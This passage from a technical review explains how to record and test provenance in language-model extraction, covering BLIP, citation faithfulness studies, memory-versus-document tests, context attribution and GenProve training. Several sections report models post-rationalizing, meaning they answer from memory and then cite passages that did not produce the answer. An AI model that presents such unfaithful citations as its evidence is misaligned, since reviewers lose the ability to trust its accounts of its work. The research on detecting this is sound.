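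The February study found such errors. When the models had to pair variables, 688 of their 4,430 wrong answers had the right pair but swapped the predictor and the outcome. On the tasks that added a method or result, 518 of 2,403 wrong answers attached a real pair to the wrong method, effect size or condition. A search for the words in these answers would often succeed, since the variables and numbers are all in the paper.

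Tan and D'Souza also report an F1 of 0.00 for complete results, which include both variables, the method, the conditions and the effect size. That figure is hard to reconcile with their error analysis, where average recall on the same task is 0.45 for papers with few results. In the November study, scores on this task ranged from 5 to 46, depending on the model and on whether it was given the papers together or separately. Complete results are clearly difficult, but the F1 of 0.00 is probably too low.

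For derived values, Tan and colleagues asked each model to return the evidence from each paper, then a combined list, then the answer. This shows which step failed. When GPT-5.4 read the papers separately and counted the countries in each field, its evidence scored 92.1 and its list 75.5, but the final count was wrong in all five fields. A reviewer who saw only the count would not know that most of the evidence was sound and that more went wrong when the model combined it.

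An exact answer can easily be wrong even when extraction is good. An average over ten papers needs ten correct sample sizes, and if each has a 95% chance of being right, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. The models could not run code in either study. Software might have prevented some mistakes in counting and averaging, but it could not have restored a country missing from the list.

### Definitions and silence

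A claim can have good support in the document and still not answer the question. Villa, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN*, used GPT-5 to extract attacks, defences and preventive measures from papers about O-RAN, a set of open standards for mobile networks. The model returned 125 items, of which 51 matched a list that people had compiled. Two of the researchers sorted the other 74 by how the papers supported them:

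| Support in the paper | Items |
|---|---|
| Explicit | 16 |
| Implicit | 13 |
| Present, but only as part of a larger attack or defence | 24 |
| Present, but as a known attack used to test a defence | 9 |
| Present, but only as a recommendation | 6 |
| Present, but as a detail of deployment or tuning | 3 |
| None | 2 |
| Unrelated to O-RAN | 1 |

Only two items were hallucinations. The 29 items with explicit or implicit support were valid findings missing from the human list. Another 42 were in the papers but did not fit the researchers' definitions. For example, a known attack that researchers use to test their own defence does not count as a new attack. A quotation would support the statement that the attack took place, but deciding whether the attack belongs on the list requires the definition. The record of such a claim should therefore cite both the passage and the definition.

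Once someone has written the definition as a list of required facts, a program can apply it. *Evidence-Grounded Constraint Checking in Construction Documents* (Mushkani, Bérard and Koseki, 2026) uses a model to extract the facts and mark each as verified, violated, missing or uncertain. A fixed program then decides that the document does not meet the rule if any fact is violated. If none is violated but one is missing, the result is "missing information". The program considers uncertain facts next, and the document passes only if every fact is verified.

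Suppose a rule requires tribunals to decide within 60 days and to name the judge. The Lindqvist decision took 40 days but names no judge, so the program returns "missing information". If the limit were 30 days, it would return "does not meet", because a late decision breaks the rule whoever the judge was. The program always gives the same result for the same inputs, but it relies on the model to extract the 40 days correctly and to detect that no judge is named.

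The fourth kind of inference, from silence, goes further than the label "not stated". The label means only that the decision does not mention an interpreter. Concluding that no interpreter attended requires the assumption that the tribunal always mentions an interpreter when one attends.

When a conclusion depends on something being absent from a document, the evidence for that absence has no source location. *No Snake Oil* (2026), a study of software packages, has the same problem when recording how a program derived its findings. It gives each derived fact an identifier that lists the rule and the facts behind it, but leaves out premises of the form "there is no such fact" because they do not refer to any particular fact. For a document, the best substitute is a record of which pages the software read and which words it looked for.

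Mushkani and colleagues never count a missing fact as a pass, but false passes were still common in their tests on 160 construction tasks. In most task types, an empty list of defects counts as a pass, so a model that overlooks a defect can still approve the document. The program can safely interpret a missing fact only if it has information that the fact should be there.

### Storing the derivation

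A derivation is easier to check if the system stores its parts separately instead of describing them in a paragraph. In a design by Chin (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Research with Large Language Models*, each derived fact keeps the facts it rests on, the reasoning and a confidence score. The score is

c = r × min(c₁, c₂, …)

where r is the strength of the reasoning, from 0 to 1, and c₁, c₂ and so on are the confidence scores of the underlying facts. With premises at 0.95 and 0.90 and a reasoning strength of 0.8, the derived fact scores 0.72.

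Under the formula, a conclusion never scores higher than its weakest premise, but the number of premises has no effect. Ten premises at 0.90 give the same score as one, although the chance that all ten are right is only 35% if their errors are independent. An assumption the model didn't list, such as the use of calendar days, doesn't change the score unless it lowers r.

*VeryTrace* (2026) records such assumptions explicitly. It converts a model's reasoning into steps labelled "assume", "deduce", "compute" or "conclude". Each step lists its premises by identifier, and any additional assumption gets its own identifier. In the tribunal's case, the steps would show that the sum depends on the assumption about calendar days, and a reviewer could reject that assumption without disputing either quotation.

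Longer derivations form a graph. *MemDerive* (2026), a test of how well AI agents keep track of changing data, represents each reference answer as a graph that leads from the answer, through any intermediate results, to the original facts and rules. If the answer is unknown, the graph ends in a marker for the missing fact, so a reviewer can see what information would settle the question. Stored links also help when someone corrects a fact. If the hearing date changes to 18 January, software can follow the links to the decision date and recalculate it.

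A system can also store the method and reuse it. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that derives new values from tables of clinical trials. A model proposes a rule and a short program, and the system compares the program's results with the model's answers on up to six rows. It accepts the program if they agree on at least 85% of the rows, which means all of them when there are six. The system then applies the program to every selected trial and saves it for later questions.

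This makes the derivation consistent and easy to inspect, but the acceptance test measures only agreement between the program and the model. If both make the same mistake about a column, the program will pass and repeat the error for every trial. A person should therefore check some of the sampled rows against the original papers before the system reuses the program.

### The explanation field

An explanation is most useful when it shows which step went wrong. If the only output for the payslip is "total correct", the reviewer has to repeat the whole check, but with the formula in the record, they can compare five numbers with the payslip and find that 560.50 should be 660.50.

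A persuasive explanation can also accompany a wrong inference. Suppose a model gives the tribunal's decision date as 13 March 2012, with the explanation "Tribunals count time in working days, and 40 working days after 17 January is 13 March." The explanation is clear, the quotations behind it are real, and the arithmetic is right if there were no public holidays. But nothing in the document supports the premise about working days, and a reviewer who finds it plausible may not notice that it has no source.

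Separate fields make this kind of gap easier to see. If the record lists "working days" as an assumption with no source location, the reviewer knows what to investigate. If the model leaves the assumption out, a program can sometimes detect the omission. For example, if the operation field contains only "add 40 days", a program that adds calendar days will get 26 February, and the mismatch with the model's date will show that something is missing.

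It also matters whether the explanation had any part in the decision. Mushkani and colleagues distinguish their record of facts and sources from a free-form rationale written after the decision. In their design, the fixed program decides from the recorded facts, so the record accurately explains that last step, but not why the model marked a fact as verified. The model outputs in their tests had no source references for individual findings, so the tests did not show whether the cited sources were correct.

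A rationale in ordinary prose may not be how the model reached its answer. For example, the model may recall the decision date from training and then work out a calculation that leads to it. The calculation is still worth checking, because it can show that the date follows from the document.

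## Testing whether the cited passages produced the answer

The checks described so far compare a claim with the document, so they would pass a date that the model recalled from training and matched to a section afterwards. To find out whether the cited passage produced the answer, researchers have to run the model again on a changed document or examine its internal calculations.

It helps to separate three properties:

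- **Support:** the passage states or implies the claim.
- **Sufficiency:** the model gives the same answer when it sees only the passage.
- **Reliance:** the model used the passage when it answered from the whole document.

Suppose a user asks when Ana Lindqvist's hearing took place, and the model answers 17 January 2012, citing section 2, "Date of hearing: 17 January 2012". Given only section 2, the model may reply that it can't tell whose hearing this was, so the section is not sufficient. A reader who knows that the whole document concerns her case will still accept it as support. When section 1, which names her as the claimant, is added, the model gives the date again, so the two sections together are sufficient. The model may still not have relied on them, because if it learned the date from a news story in training, it would have given the same answer without them.

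A passage can also be sufficient without supporting the claim. A model that memorized the date during training may output it when given only section 1, which contains no date.

### Finding the smallest passage that gives the same answer

Lin and colleagues built a tool called BLIP to find sufficient passages, with the police use-of-force files as their main example. From one 35-page file, GPT-4o-mini returns the name "Officer Anderson, Maya". An engineer on the project had written a search for words such as "Officer" and "Captain", which made reviewing about seven times faster but missed relevant passages and returned many irrelevant ones. BLIP instead looks for a few sentences from which the same model gives the same name.

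The obvious alternative is to ask the model which sentences it used. Lin and colleagues gave three models a question, the answer and the numbered sentences of a document, and asked for the sentences that contributed to the answer. They then repeated the question with only those sentences. Across five collections of 500 questions each, GPT-4o-mini reproduced the answer in 65% of cases, GPT-4o in 74% and Gemini 2 Flash in 53%. Newer models may do better. A failure doesn't mean that the chosen sentences were irrelevant, since the model may have left out only the one that names the person or company.

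BLIP guarantees that the answer can be reproduced. A selection of sentences from the text, kept in their original order, is a **verifiable provenance** if the model that gave the answer returns the same answer, or an equivalent one, when given the question and those sentences. A language model judges whether two answers are equivalent, such as "2012" and "year 2012". In a test on 2,000 pairs of sentences, such judges were right about 94% of the time.

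The whole text always meets this definition, so the selection also has to be short. P is **minimal** if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer. Testing every possible selection would take too long, since even nine sentences give 2⁹ = 512 selections.

Suppose a longer version of the tribunal's decision has nine sentences. Sentence 4 gives the hearing date, sentence 5 says that the decision followed 40 days later, and sentences 7 to 9 explain how to appeal against the decision. The model reads all nine and gives the decision date as 26 February 2012. BLIP then works in two phases:

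- **Prune:** Software divides the text into blocks (normally 20, but three blocks of three sentences here) and ranks them by their similarity to the question and answer. The appeal instructions mention the decision repeatedly, so sentences 7 to 9 rank first and 4 to 6 second. From sentences 7 to 9 alone, the model can't give the date. From sentences 4 to 9, it answers 26 February, so the software discards sentences 1 to 3.
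- **Refine:** The software removes one sentence at a time, starting from the end. The answer stays the same without sentences 9, 8, 7 and 6. It changes without 5 or without 4, so both stay. A second pass finds nothing more to remove.

The result is sentences 4 and 5, after ten calls to the model. If ten or more sentences remain after pruning, BLIP removes them in batches of one, two, four and so on, and returns to single sentences when a removal changes the answer. Working from the end also saves money, because successive prompts begin with the same text and providers charge less for text that the model has just processed.

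### When more text changes the answer

Deleting sentences step by step works well only if longer selections usually give the same answer as shorter ones, but adding a sentence can change the answer. Suppose that sentence 3 gives the hearing date, sentence 6 mentions a second hearing, and sentence 7 says that the tribunal cancelled the second hearing. The model may answer correctly from sentence 3 alone and from all three sentences, but give the wrong date from sentences 3 and 6.

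Lin and colleagues call a task **strongly monotonic** if adding sentences from the text to a verifiable provenance never changes the answer. The example task is not strongly monotonic, because adding sentence 6 can change the answer. A task is **weakly monotonic** if, starting from any verifiable provenance, the remaining sentences can be added one by one in some order without changing the answer. In the example, sentence 7 would have to be added before sentence 6. In their tests, 88% to 94% of randomly enlarged selections still gave the same answer, depending on the model. In 97% to 99% of the tasks, there was an order in which the remaining sentences could be added one by one without changing the answer.

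They also argue that in a weakly monotonic task, no shorter selection inside a minimal provenance can give the answer. The proof has a gap. It assumes that the path from the shorter selection to the full text passes through the minimal one, which the definition does not require. For example, in a text of four sentences, the answer might follow from these selections and no others:

- sentence 1
- sentences 1 and 4
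- sentences 1, 3 and 4
- sentences 1, 2 and 3
- the whole text

Any selection can be expanded to the whole text. Sentences 1, 2 and 3 are minimal as a set because removing any one of them changes the answer, even though sentence 1 alone would be enough. Strong monotonicity rules out such cases. In practice, BLIP's passages are always minimal in the sense defined above, but a reader may occasionally get more text than necessary.

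### Accuracy, size and cost

BLIP's passages reproduce the answer in 100% of cases because the software tests each selection before returning it. Their size and cost are more informative. The figures below are for the version Lin and colleagues recommend, with GPT-4o-mini. Cost is relative to the cost of answering the original question.

| Questions about | Average length in tokens | Share of the text returned | Additional cost | Seconds |
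|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (Qasper) | 8,972 | 3.3% | 1.3 times | 8.0 |
| Wikipedia pages (NL_DEV) | 7,957 | 4.6% | 1.1 times | 8.3 |
| Several Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA) | 1,233 | 7.9% | 1.1 times | 4.0 |
| Legal contracts (CUAD) | 9,964 | 2.8% | 1.4 times | 9.8 |
| Medical research (PubMedQA) | 891 | 11.3% | 1.2 times | 4.2 |

A user therefore pays a little more than double in total and gets a passage of about 100 to 370 tokens. Two further tests used questions about tables where the correct rows were already known. BLIP returned exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of the questions, compared with 62% to 79% when GPT-4o named the rows itself.

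### Where sufficiency misleads

If the model misreads the whole document, BLIP finds the sentences from which the model makes the same mistake, and it can do this as reliably as it reproduces a right answer. Those sentences may still help a reader notice the mistake. In a small user study, one passage from a police file read "Involved officer: reporting officer – John Smith" (an invented name), which left it unclear whether he had used force or only written the report. The passage was enough for the model to name him, but a journalist would need to read more before publishing.

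A correct answer can also come from the wrong passage. For example, if the user asks when a paper was published, the same year may appear next to another paper in the reference list. BLIP can therefore look for different passages one at a time until the user finds one convincing. Looking for up to five passages raises the additional cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times the cost of answering the original question.

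Calculations cause a different problem. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, and so is the average of the single number 3. That number alone therefore counts as a minimal provenance, although nobody could check the average without the other four. A question about which officers a file mentions "at most three times" has the same problem, because one mention of each officer gives the same answer. Lin and colleagues recommend the method for finding, combining and counting facts, but not for averages or questions that involve negation.

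The definitions also give an awkward result for "not stated", where the smallest sufficient passage is no text at all. A model that finds no judge's name in the whole decision will find none in an empty document either. The result can also be empty when a model has memorized the answer. For a hearing date, an empty result would be a useful warning that the model can give the date without the document. The problem is less obvious when a model needs one sentence to identify the case and has memorized the rest. BLIP would then return the sentence that names Ana Lindqvist as evidence for a date that the sentence does not contain.

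### A citation that agrees with the model's memory

Sufficiency tests show what the model can do with a passage, but not whether it relied on that passage when it answered from the original input. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) define a citation as faithful if the document is among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on the statement. A citation that meets only the first two conditions is correct but unfaithful.

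Such a citation can result from post-rationalization, in which the model answers from parametric memory and then searches for a document that matches its answer. In Wallat and colleagues' example, a model that has memorized the capital of Germany may cite a document that names the capital, or one about Berlin's nightlife just because it contains the word "Berlin".

They looked for signs of this behaviour in Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations. The experiment had three steps:

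1. The model answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered again, and the researchers counted how often it now cited the altered passage.

The model cited 57% of the altered passages that it had previously judged relevant but not cited, and 55% of those it had cited for something else. When the researchers added the phrase to random documents, the model cited 12% of them.

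The 57% is the success rate of a trap in which a passage ended with a phrase from the model's own answer, which ordinary passages don't do. It is not the share of all citations that are unfaithful, as the paper's abstract suggests, or a figure for current citation systems in general, as *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports. The 12% seems to leave out the roughly 30% of cases in which the model did not repeat the phrase in its new answer.

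Another objection is that the altered passage really does contain the phrase, so a model that cites it may be following its instructions clumsily. The model might also cite a passage again without any added phrase if it had already cited that passage for something else. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model on one set of questions, and that the test assumes the added text does not change how the model reaches its answer. The result is also weak evidence about whether the model answered from memory, since a model could read the answer in the right passage and then cite the wrong one because the words match.

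### Repeating the experiment with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. They added the missing comparison by subtracting the rate at which the model cited the same passage without the added phrase. They also counted a citation only if it belonged to the sentence the phrase came from.

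In one of their examples, the model correctly says that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cites the article about him. The researchers then add "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an episode of a Batman cartoon. The model gives the same answer but cites the plot summary, although the article about Ledger is still in the prompt.

For passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, the results were:

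| Questions | Sentences whose citation moved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

These rates are far below 57%, but they don't refute it, because the model, the prompt and the choice of phrase all differed. The range from 2.9% to 14.8% within one model is a good reason not to quote any single figure as a property of language models.

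The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the added phrase, the model cited all of these passages somewhere in its answer, because the researchers had chosen passages that it cited. With the phrase, it cited 79% to 90% of them, a rate that would look alarming without the control. When the researchers counted only citations for the right sentence, the phrase raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

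Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using rewards based mainly on correct answers. The agents' citations moved about as often as the original model's, and one agent did slightly worse on RAGTruth. This is unsurprising because the rewards did not depend on which passage the agent cited. The test could have missed a change of less than about seven percentage points.

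### How one model decides to cite

If a few matching words can change which source a model cites, the model may have an internal shortcut for choosing sources. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for one in the calculations inside Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They gave it short factual questions, each with a one-sentence document that was either relevant or irrelevant. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document says that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the irrelevant one states the same kind of fact about something else. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

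Their method, activation patching, compares the two runs. As a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. The researchers save the activations from the run with the relevant document and copy some of them into the same place in the run with the irrelevant one. If the model then tends to add a citation, the copied activations carried information that matters for citing. The reverse swap shows which parts of the model are necessary for citing.

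They measure the tendency to cite by comparing the logits of two possible next tokens after the answer: an opening square bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop, which ends the sentence. Let d be the first logit minus the second. The score for a patch is

score = (d_patched − d_irrelevant) / (d_relevant − d_irrelevant)

If d is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after the patch, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, which means the patch has restored half of the tendency to cite.

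An early layer seems to mark the word "Uganda" in the document, and the model then passes this information to "Uganda" in the question. Patching the activations at that second word could restore or remove the citation, although the question was the same in both runs. Many components in the middle layers also contribute. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but no single component could restore most of it. The activations at the answer were not among the most important.

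From this, van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may choose its citations in parallel with producing the answer, based largely on whether the document and the question name the same thing. Their evidence for the matching is fairly strong, but they did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. Matching was also a very good strategy with the irrelevant documents they used. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital, or a tribunal decision that names Ana Lindqvist but gives no hearing date.

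They also scaled the outputs of the components they had found. Multiplying the outputs by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected the accuracy of the answers. Multiplying the outputs of other components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. On 6,808 questions with several documents, the same method raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

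Such adjustments can make citations more correct without making them more faithful, because they can add or remove a citation without changing the answer. The study also covers only one small model and very short factual answers, so a current model may not use the same shortcut on a 35-page police file.

### Changing the facts in the document

Researchers can change the fact itself to find out where the answer came from, since a moved citation does not reveal this. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a value that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the tribunal's decision were changed to give the hearing year as 1985 instead of 2012, a model that used the document would output 1985, while one that answered from memory would still output 2012.

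In tests of six open models on Wikipedia-based questions, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers came from memory by this measure. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters, possibly because larger models remember more facts.

The rate also depends on how implausible the new value is. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the researchers moved a date by 2 to 5 years, in 8.2% when they moved it by 18 to 40 years, and in 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. The model therefore answers from memory partly because the new value looks wrong. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave the date from the passages, added the date from memory and noted that the source seemed mistaken. Such an answer is much more useful to a reader than one that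 gives a single date without mentioning the conflict.

The edit makes the document contradict the model's memory, which most documents don't do. When the two agree, the method can't show which produced the answer. A model might follow the document in those cases and rely on memory only when the text looks wrong. The measured rates are best read as how often a model ignores the document when the two disagree.

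Citations did not help detect which answers came from memory. The four largest models tested attached citations to 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as to answers from the passages. Entailment models could not distinguish the two groups either. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is because a model picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That explanation is sound for ordinary documents, but it does not fit their experiment, because the edit had removed the remembered value from every passage. All 35 of Qwen2.5-7B's answers from memory cited a passage that did not contain the value. A good support check should have rejected them, so the failure seems to lie with the entailment models.

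### Removing the evidence

A stricter test deletes the evidence, so nothing is left to contradict the model's memory. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to models that check factual claims. Each model reads a claim and a list of sentences, answers "support", "refute" or "not enough information", and cites the sentences it used. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, up to four times. A model that relies on its evidence should soon switch to "not enough information".

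The table shows how much of each model's original accuracy remained on FEVER, a collection of claims about Wikipedia articles. Lower is better, because a correct verdict without evidence suggests that the model is using its memory.

| Model | After the first deletion | After the fourth deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 33% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | 2% |
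| Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary fine-tuning | 89% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with REAL | 1% | 0% |

Some of the verdicts that survive the first deletion are justified. If two sentences give the hearing date and the model cites only one, deleting that one leaves the other, and the model should keep its answer. This probably explains much of the difference between the columns for Gemini and Qwen, whose verdicts had almost all disappeared by the fourth deletion. It explains less for Llama, which still had about a third of its original accuracy after four deletions. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely separate leftover evidence from memory.

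The REAL training method shows the model each claim twice, once with the full list of sentences and once with the evidence deleted. The model is trained to give the correct verdict and cite its evidence in the first case, and to answer "not enough information" without a citation in the second. Three other language models first search for supporting sentences that the original annotators had not marked, so that training doesn't penalize justified answers. After this training, the Llama model dropped its verdict almost every time its evidence was deleted, and the effect carried over to claims about science, climate and COVID-19.

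The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is less impressive than it looks, because the ordinary version was trained only on claims with complete evidence and so had no examples where the correct answer was "not enough information". Its tendency to avoid that answer may reflect the missing examples more than reliance on memory. REAL's initial accuracy on the climate claims was also lower, at 74.9% compared with 84.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, though the two differed by about one point or less on the other three collections.

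### Scoring the influence of each passage

Context attribution methods also use deletion to score every passage, by measuring how much the probability of an answer falls when parts of the input are removed. Suppose the model gives "17 January 2012" a probability of 0.95 with the whole decision and 0.05 without section 2. Section 2 would get a high score, and a section whose removal changes nothing would score near zero.

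Removing passages one at a time requires a run of the model for each passage, and it underrates passages that repeat the same information. If two sections give the date, removing either one has little effect, so both get low scores. ContextCite, a widely used method from 2024, instead removes random combinations of passages. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the answer's probability from which passages are present, and each passage's score is its weight in that formula. According to *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces answers through long conversations with AI agents, each use of ContextCite takes 64 runs of the model. Methods based on the model's attention weights take one run.

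Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation this requires. AttriBoT estimates the effect of removing each passage by reusing earlier calculations, testing groups of passages before single ones, and substituting a smaller model. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are needed to estimate all the removal effects with a guarantee.

Scores that take less compute can still mislead when the model learned the answer in training. If it learned the hearing date that way, removing section 2 might lower the answer's probability only from 0.95 to 0.90, and the section would look unimportant. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, on models before and after fine-tuning on relevant material. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the passage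 rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings.

Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the fact. That criticism is fair if someone uses the scores to choose evidence for a reader. But a low score is the right result if someone uses them to test whether the model needed the passage. An irrelevant passage also gets a low score, so the score alone does not distinguish it from a relevant passage whose content the model had already learned.

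The scores are also not very good at identifying answers from memory. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen answer from memory and one from the document in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. Removing one passage at a time gave 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model. The best method compared the probability of the disputed value itself with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79. Even this method was not accurate enough to flag individual answers, partly because answers from memory are rare and false alarms would outnumber them. Abbas and colleagues add that it measures what the model had memorized, which the model does not always use in its answer.

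Most of these methods also need the model's probabilities. BLIP, the edited documents and the deletion test need only its answers, so they work with any chat service.

### What an "extracted" label is worth

A model's "extracted" label on its own claim is useful as a statement about the document that a reader or a program can check, but it is poor evidence of how the model produced the claim. Models attach citations to answers recalled from memory about as readily as to answers taken from the text, so they will probably label both "extracted".

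If someone has checked that section 2 gives the date, it hardly matters for that entry whether the model used the section, because the table is correct either way. It matters much more when people draw conclusions about claims that nobody has checked. Suppose a team checks the dates for 50 tribunal decisions, all from well-known cases, and finds every one correct. If the model remembered those dates from news reports, the result is weak evidence of its accuracy on 5,000 obscure cases.

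Whether the cited passage produced the answer also matters when a document changes. If the tribunal issues an amended decision with a new hearing date, a model that answers from memory may keep returning the old date. Checking whether the passage supports the answer should catch this, if someone repeats the check on the amended decision.

A citation that omits conflicting evidence is harder to catch. Suppose section 2 gives the hearing date as 17 January and section 4 gives it as 18 January. A model that has memorized the first date may cite section 2 and leave out section 4. The citation passes every check of whether the cited passage supports the answer, but the reader doesn't learn that the document contradicts itself. A search of the whole document for other hearing dates would reveal the conflict.

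A team can estimate the risk on its own documents by editing copies of a sample. It could change the hearing date from 17 January 2012 to 19 January 2012 wherever it appears, then ask the model for the date again. Small changes are better because a model may reject an implausible date that it would otherwise have copied. The team could also delete the date from a second set of copies, where the right answer becomes "not stated". If the model still returns 17 January, either the edit missed a mention of the date or the model is not taking it from the document.

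## Training models to write provenance with the answer

Many systems produce provenance records by prompting the model for them or by using software to search the document after the model answers. Developers can also train a model to write a record with every sentence. Training teaches the format well, but the quality of the records depends on what the training rewards.

### Citing afterwards or while writing

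Developers don't need to retrain the model to improve a system that adds citations after the answer is written. However, the claims are already fixed when the search for supporting passages begins, so the search is post-rationalization by design.

A model that cites while writing can use its earlier provenance records when it chooses the next sentence, but it may still pick each source after writing the claim. In *GenProve*, which the rest of this section covers, the model writes each sentence before the record that names its evidence.

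*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods that cite while writing with four that cite afterwards, nearly all using the same small Llama model. On ALCE, a set of open questions, the most elaborate method for citing afterwards found 75% of the reference citations, and its counterpart for citing while writing found 37%. On FEVER, the collection of claims about Wikipedia, citing while writing was more often correct (94% against 75%) but found far fewer of the citations (27% against 74%). The 94% probably leaves out claims without a citation, because the correctness score combines precision and recall, and a method that finds 27% of the citations could not exceed 43% on such a score.

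Human reviewers found every claim supported in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and in 69% of those with citations written during the answer. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses. But the methods differed in more than timing, and none of those that cite while writing used a reward for correct citations in training.

### Learning from examples and from rewards

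Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect questions with good answers and adjust the model to make each token of those answers more probable. If the answers contain provenance records, the model learns to write them too. However, a wrong sentence number is only one token in a long answer, and this kind of training penalizes it much like an unusual choice of word.

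Reinforcement learning scores whole answers instead. A common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on reward models, describes. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward r. The advantage of an answer is

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four answers get rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training then makes the last answer more probable and the first less probable. If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting version.

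### GenProve and its training data

In *GenProve*, from January 2026, Wei and colleagues used both methods to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. After each sentence, the model writes one or more triples, which consist of a document number, a sentence number and a relation (quotation, compression or inference). For the tribunal's decision date, the correct record would be:

- document 1, sentence 2, inference
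- document 1, sentence 5, inference

The ReFInE training data started as a public collection of questions with source documents and long answers. Software split the documents and answers into sentences, and GPT-4o proposed triples for each answer sentence. Three annotators removed unusable examples. Three experts then checked whether the cited sentences fully supported each claim and whether the relations were right, and they corrected or discarded any that failed either check.

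The reported size of ReFInE is 12,540 instances for fine-tuning, 5,256 for reinforcement learning and 4,838 for testing. However, the reported total of 11,467 provenance tags, at an average of 3.96 per answer, implies only about 2,900 answers, so the instances are probably triples. At 7.64 triples per answer, the test set would contain about 630 answers, and small differences in the results may be due to chance.

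### A reward in two parts

The reward for reinforcement learning is a weighted sum of a content score and a provenance score. To compute the content score, software matches each sentence the model wrote with the most similar sentence in the reference answer, measures how many words the two share in the same order, and averages the results. A sentence that resembles nothing in the reference counts as zero in the average.

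To compute the provenance score, software takes each sentence in the reference answer, finds the most similar sentence in the model's answer, and compares their triples. Precision is the share of the model's triples that are correct, recall is the share of the reference triples that the model found, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The provenance score is the average F1 over the reference sentences. A reference sentence without a close enough match counts as zero, so the model loses points for leaving things out.

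Suppose the model writes "The Tribunal issued its decision on 26 February 2012". It gives the correct triple for sentence 2, misses the one for sentence 5, and adds a wrong one for sentence 1, which only names the claimant. One of its two triples is correct, so precision is 1/2. It found one of the two reference triples, so recall is also 1/2, and F1 is 0.5. F1 would be 0.67 if the model left out the wrong triple, or 0.8 if it kept the wrong triple but also gave the missing one.

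A triple counts only if all three parts match the reference. If the model cites sentences 2 and 5 but labels the second "compression", F1 is again 0.5, although the reader would find both premises. F1 is also 0.5 if the model cites a different sentence that also says the decision came 40 days after the hearing. GPT-4o drafted the reference triples, and the experts checked whether the proposed evidence was sufficient. That check does not require a search for equally good alternatives, so the reward can penalize valid evidence.

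### Results by model and by relation

Wei and colleagues compared the trained model with 14 others. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 5, and three human experts rated a sample of 200. Five of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Provenance F1 | Model judge | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 51.21 | 3.14 | 3.36 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44.55 | 2.63 | 2.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.92 | 2.57 | 2.60 |
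| Qwen3-8B before training | 32.53 | 2.25 | 2.42 |
| GPT-5 | 17.88 | 2.23 | 2.72 |

An 8-billion-parameter model outperformed much larger ones, but it had learned ReFInE's conventions from thousands of examples, while the others had only instructions and one example. GPT-5's results show how much this can matter. Its F1 was among the lowest, yet the human experts ranked it second overall. On provenance alone they gave it 3.17, close to Gemini's 3.23, although its F1 was less than half of Gemini's. F1 evidently depends on how closely an output matches the reference as well as on the quality of the evidence.

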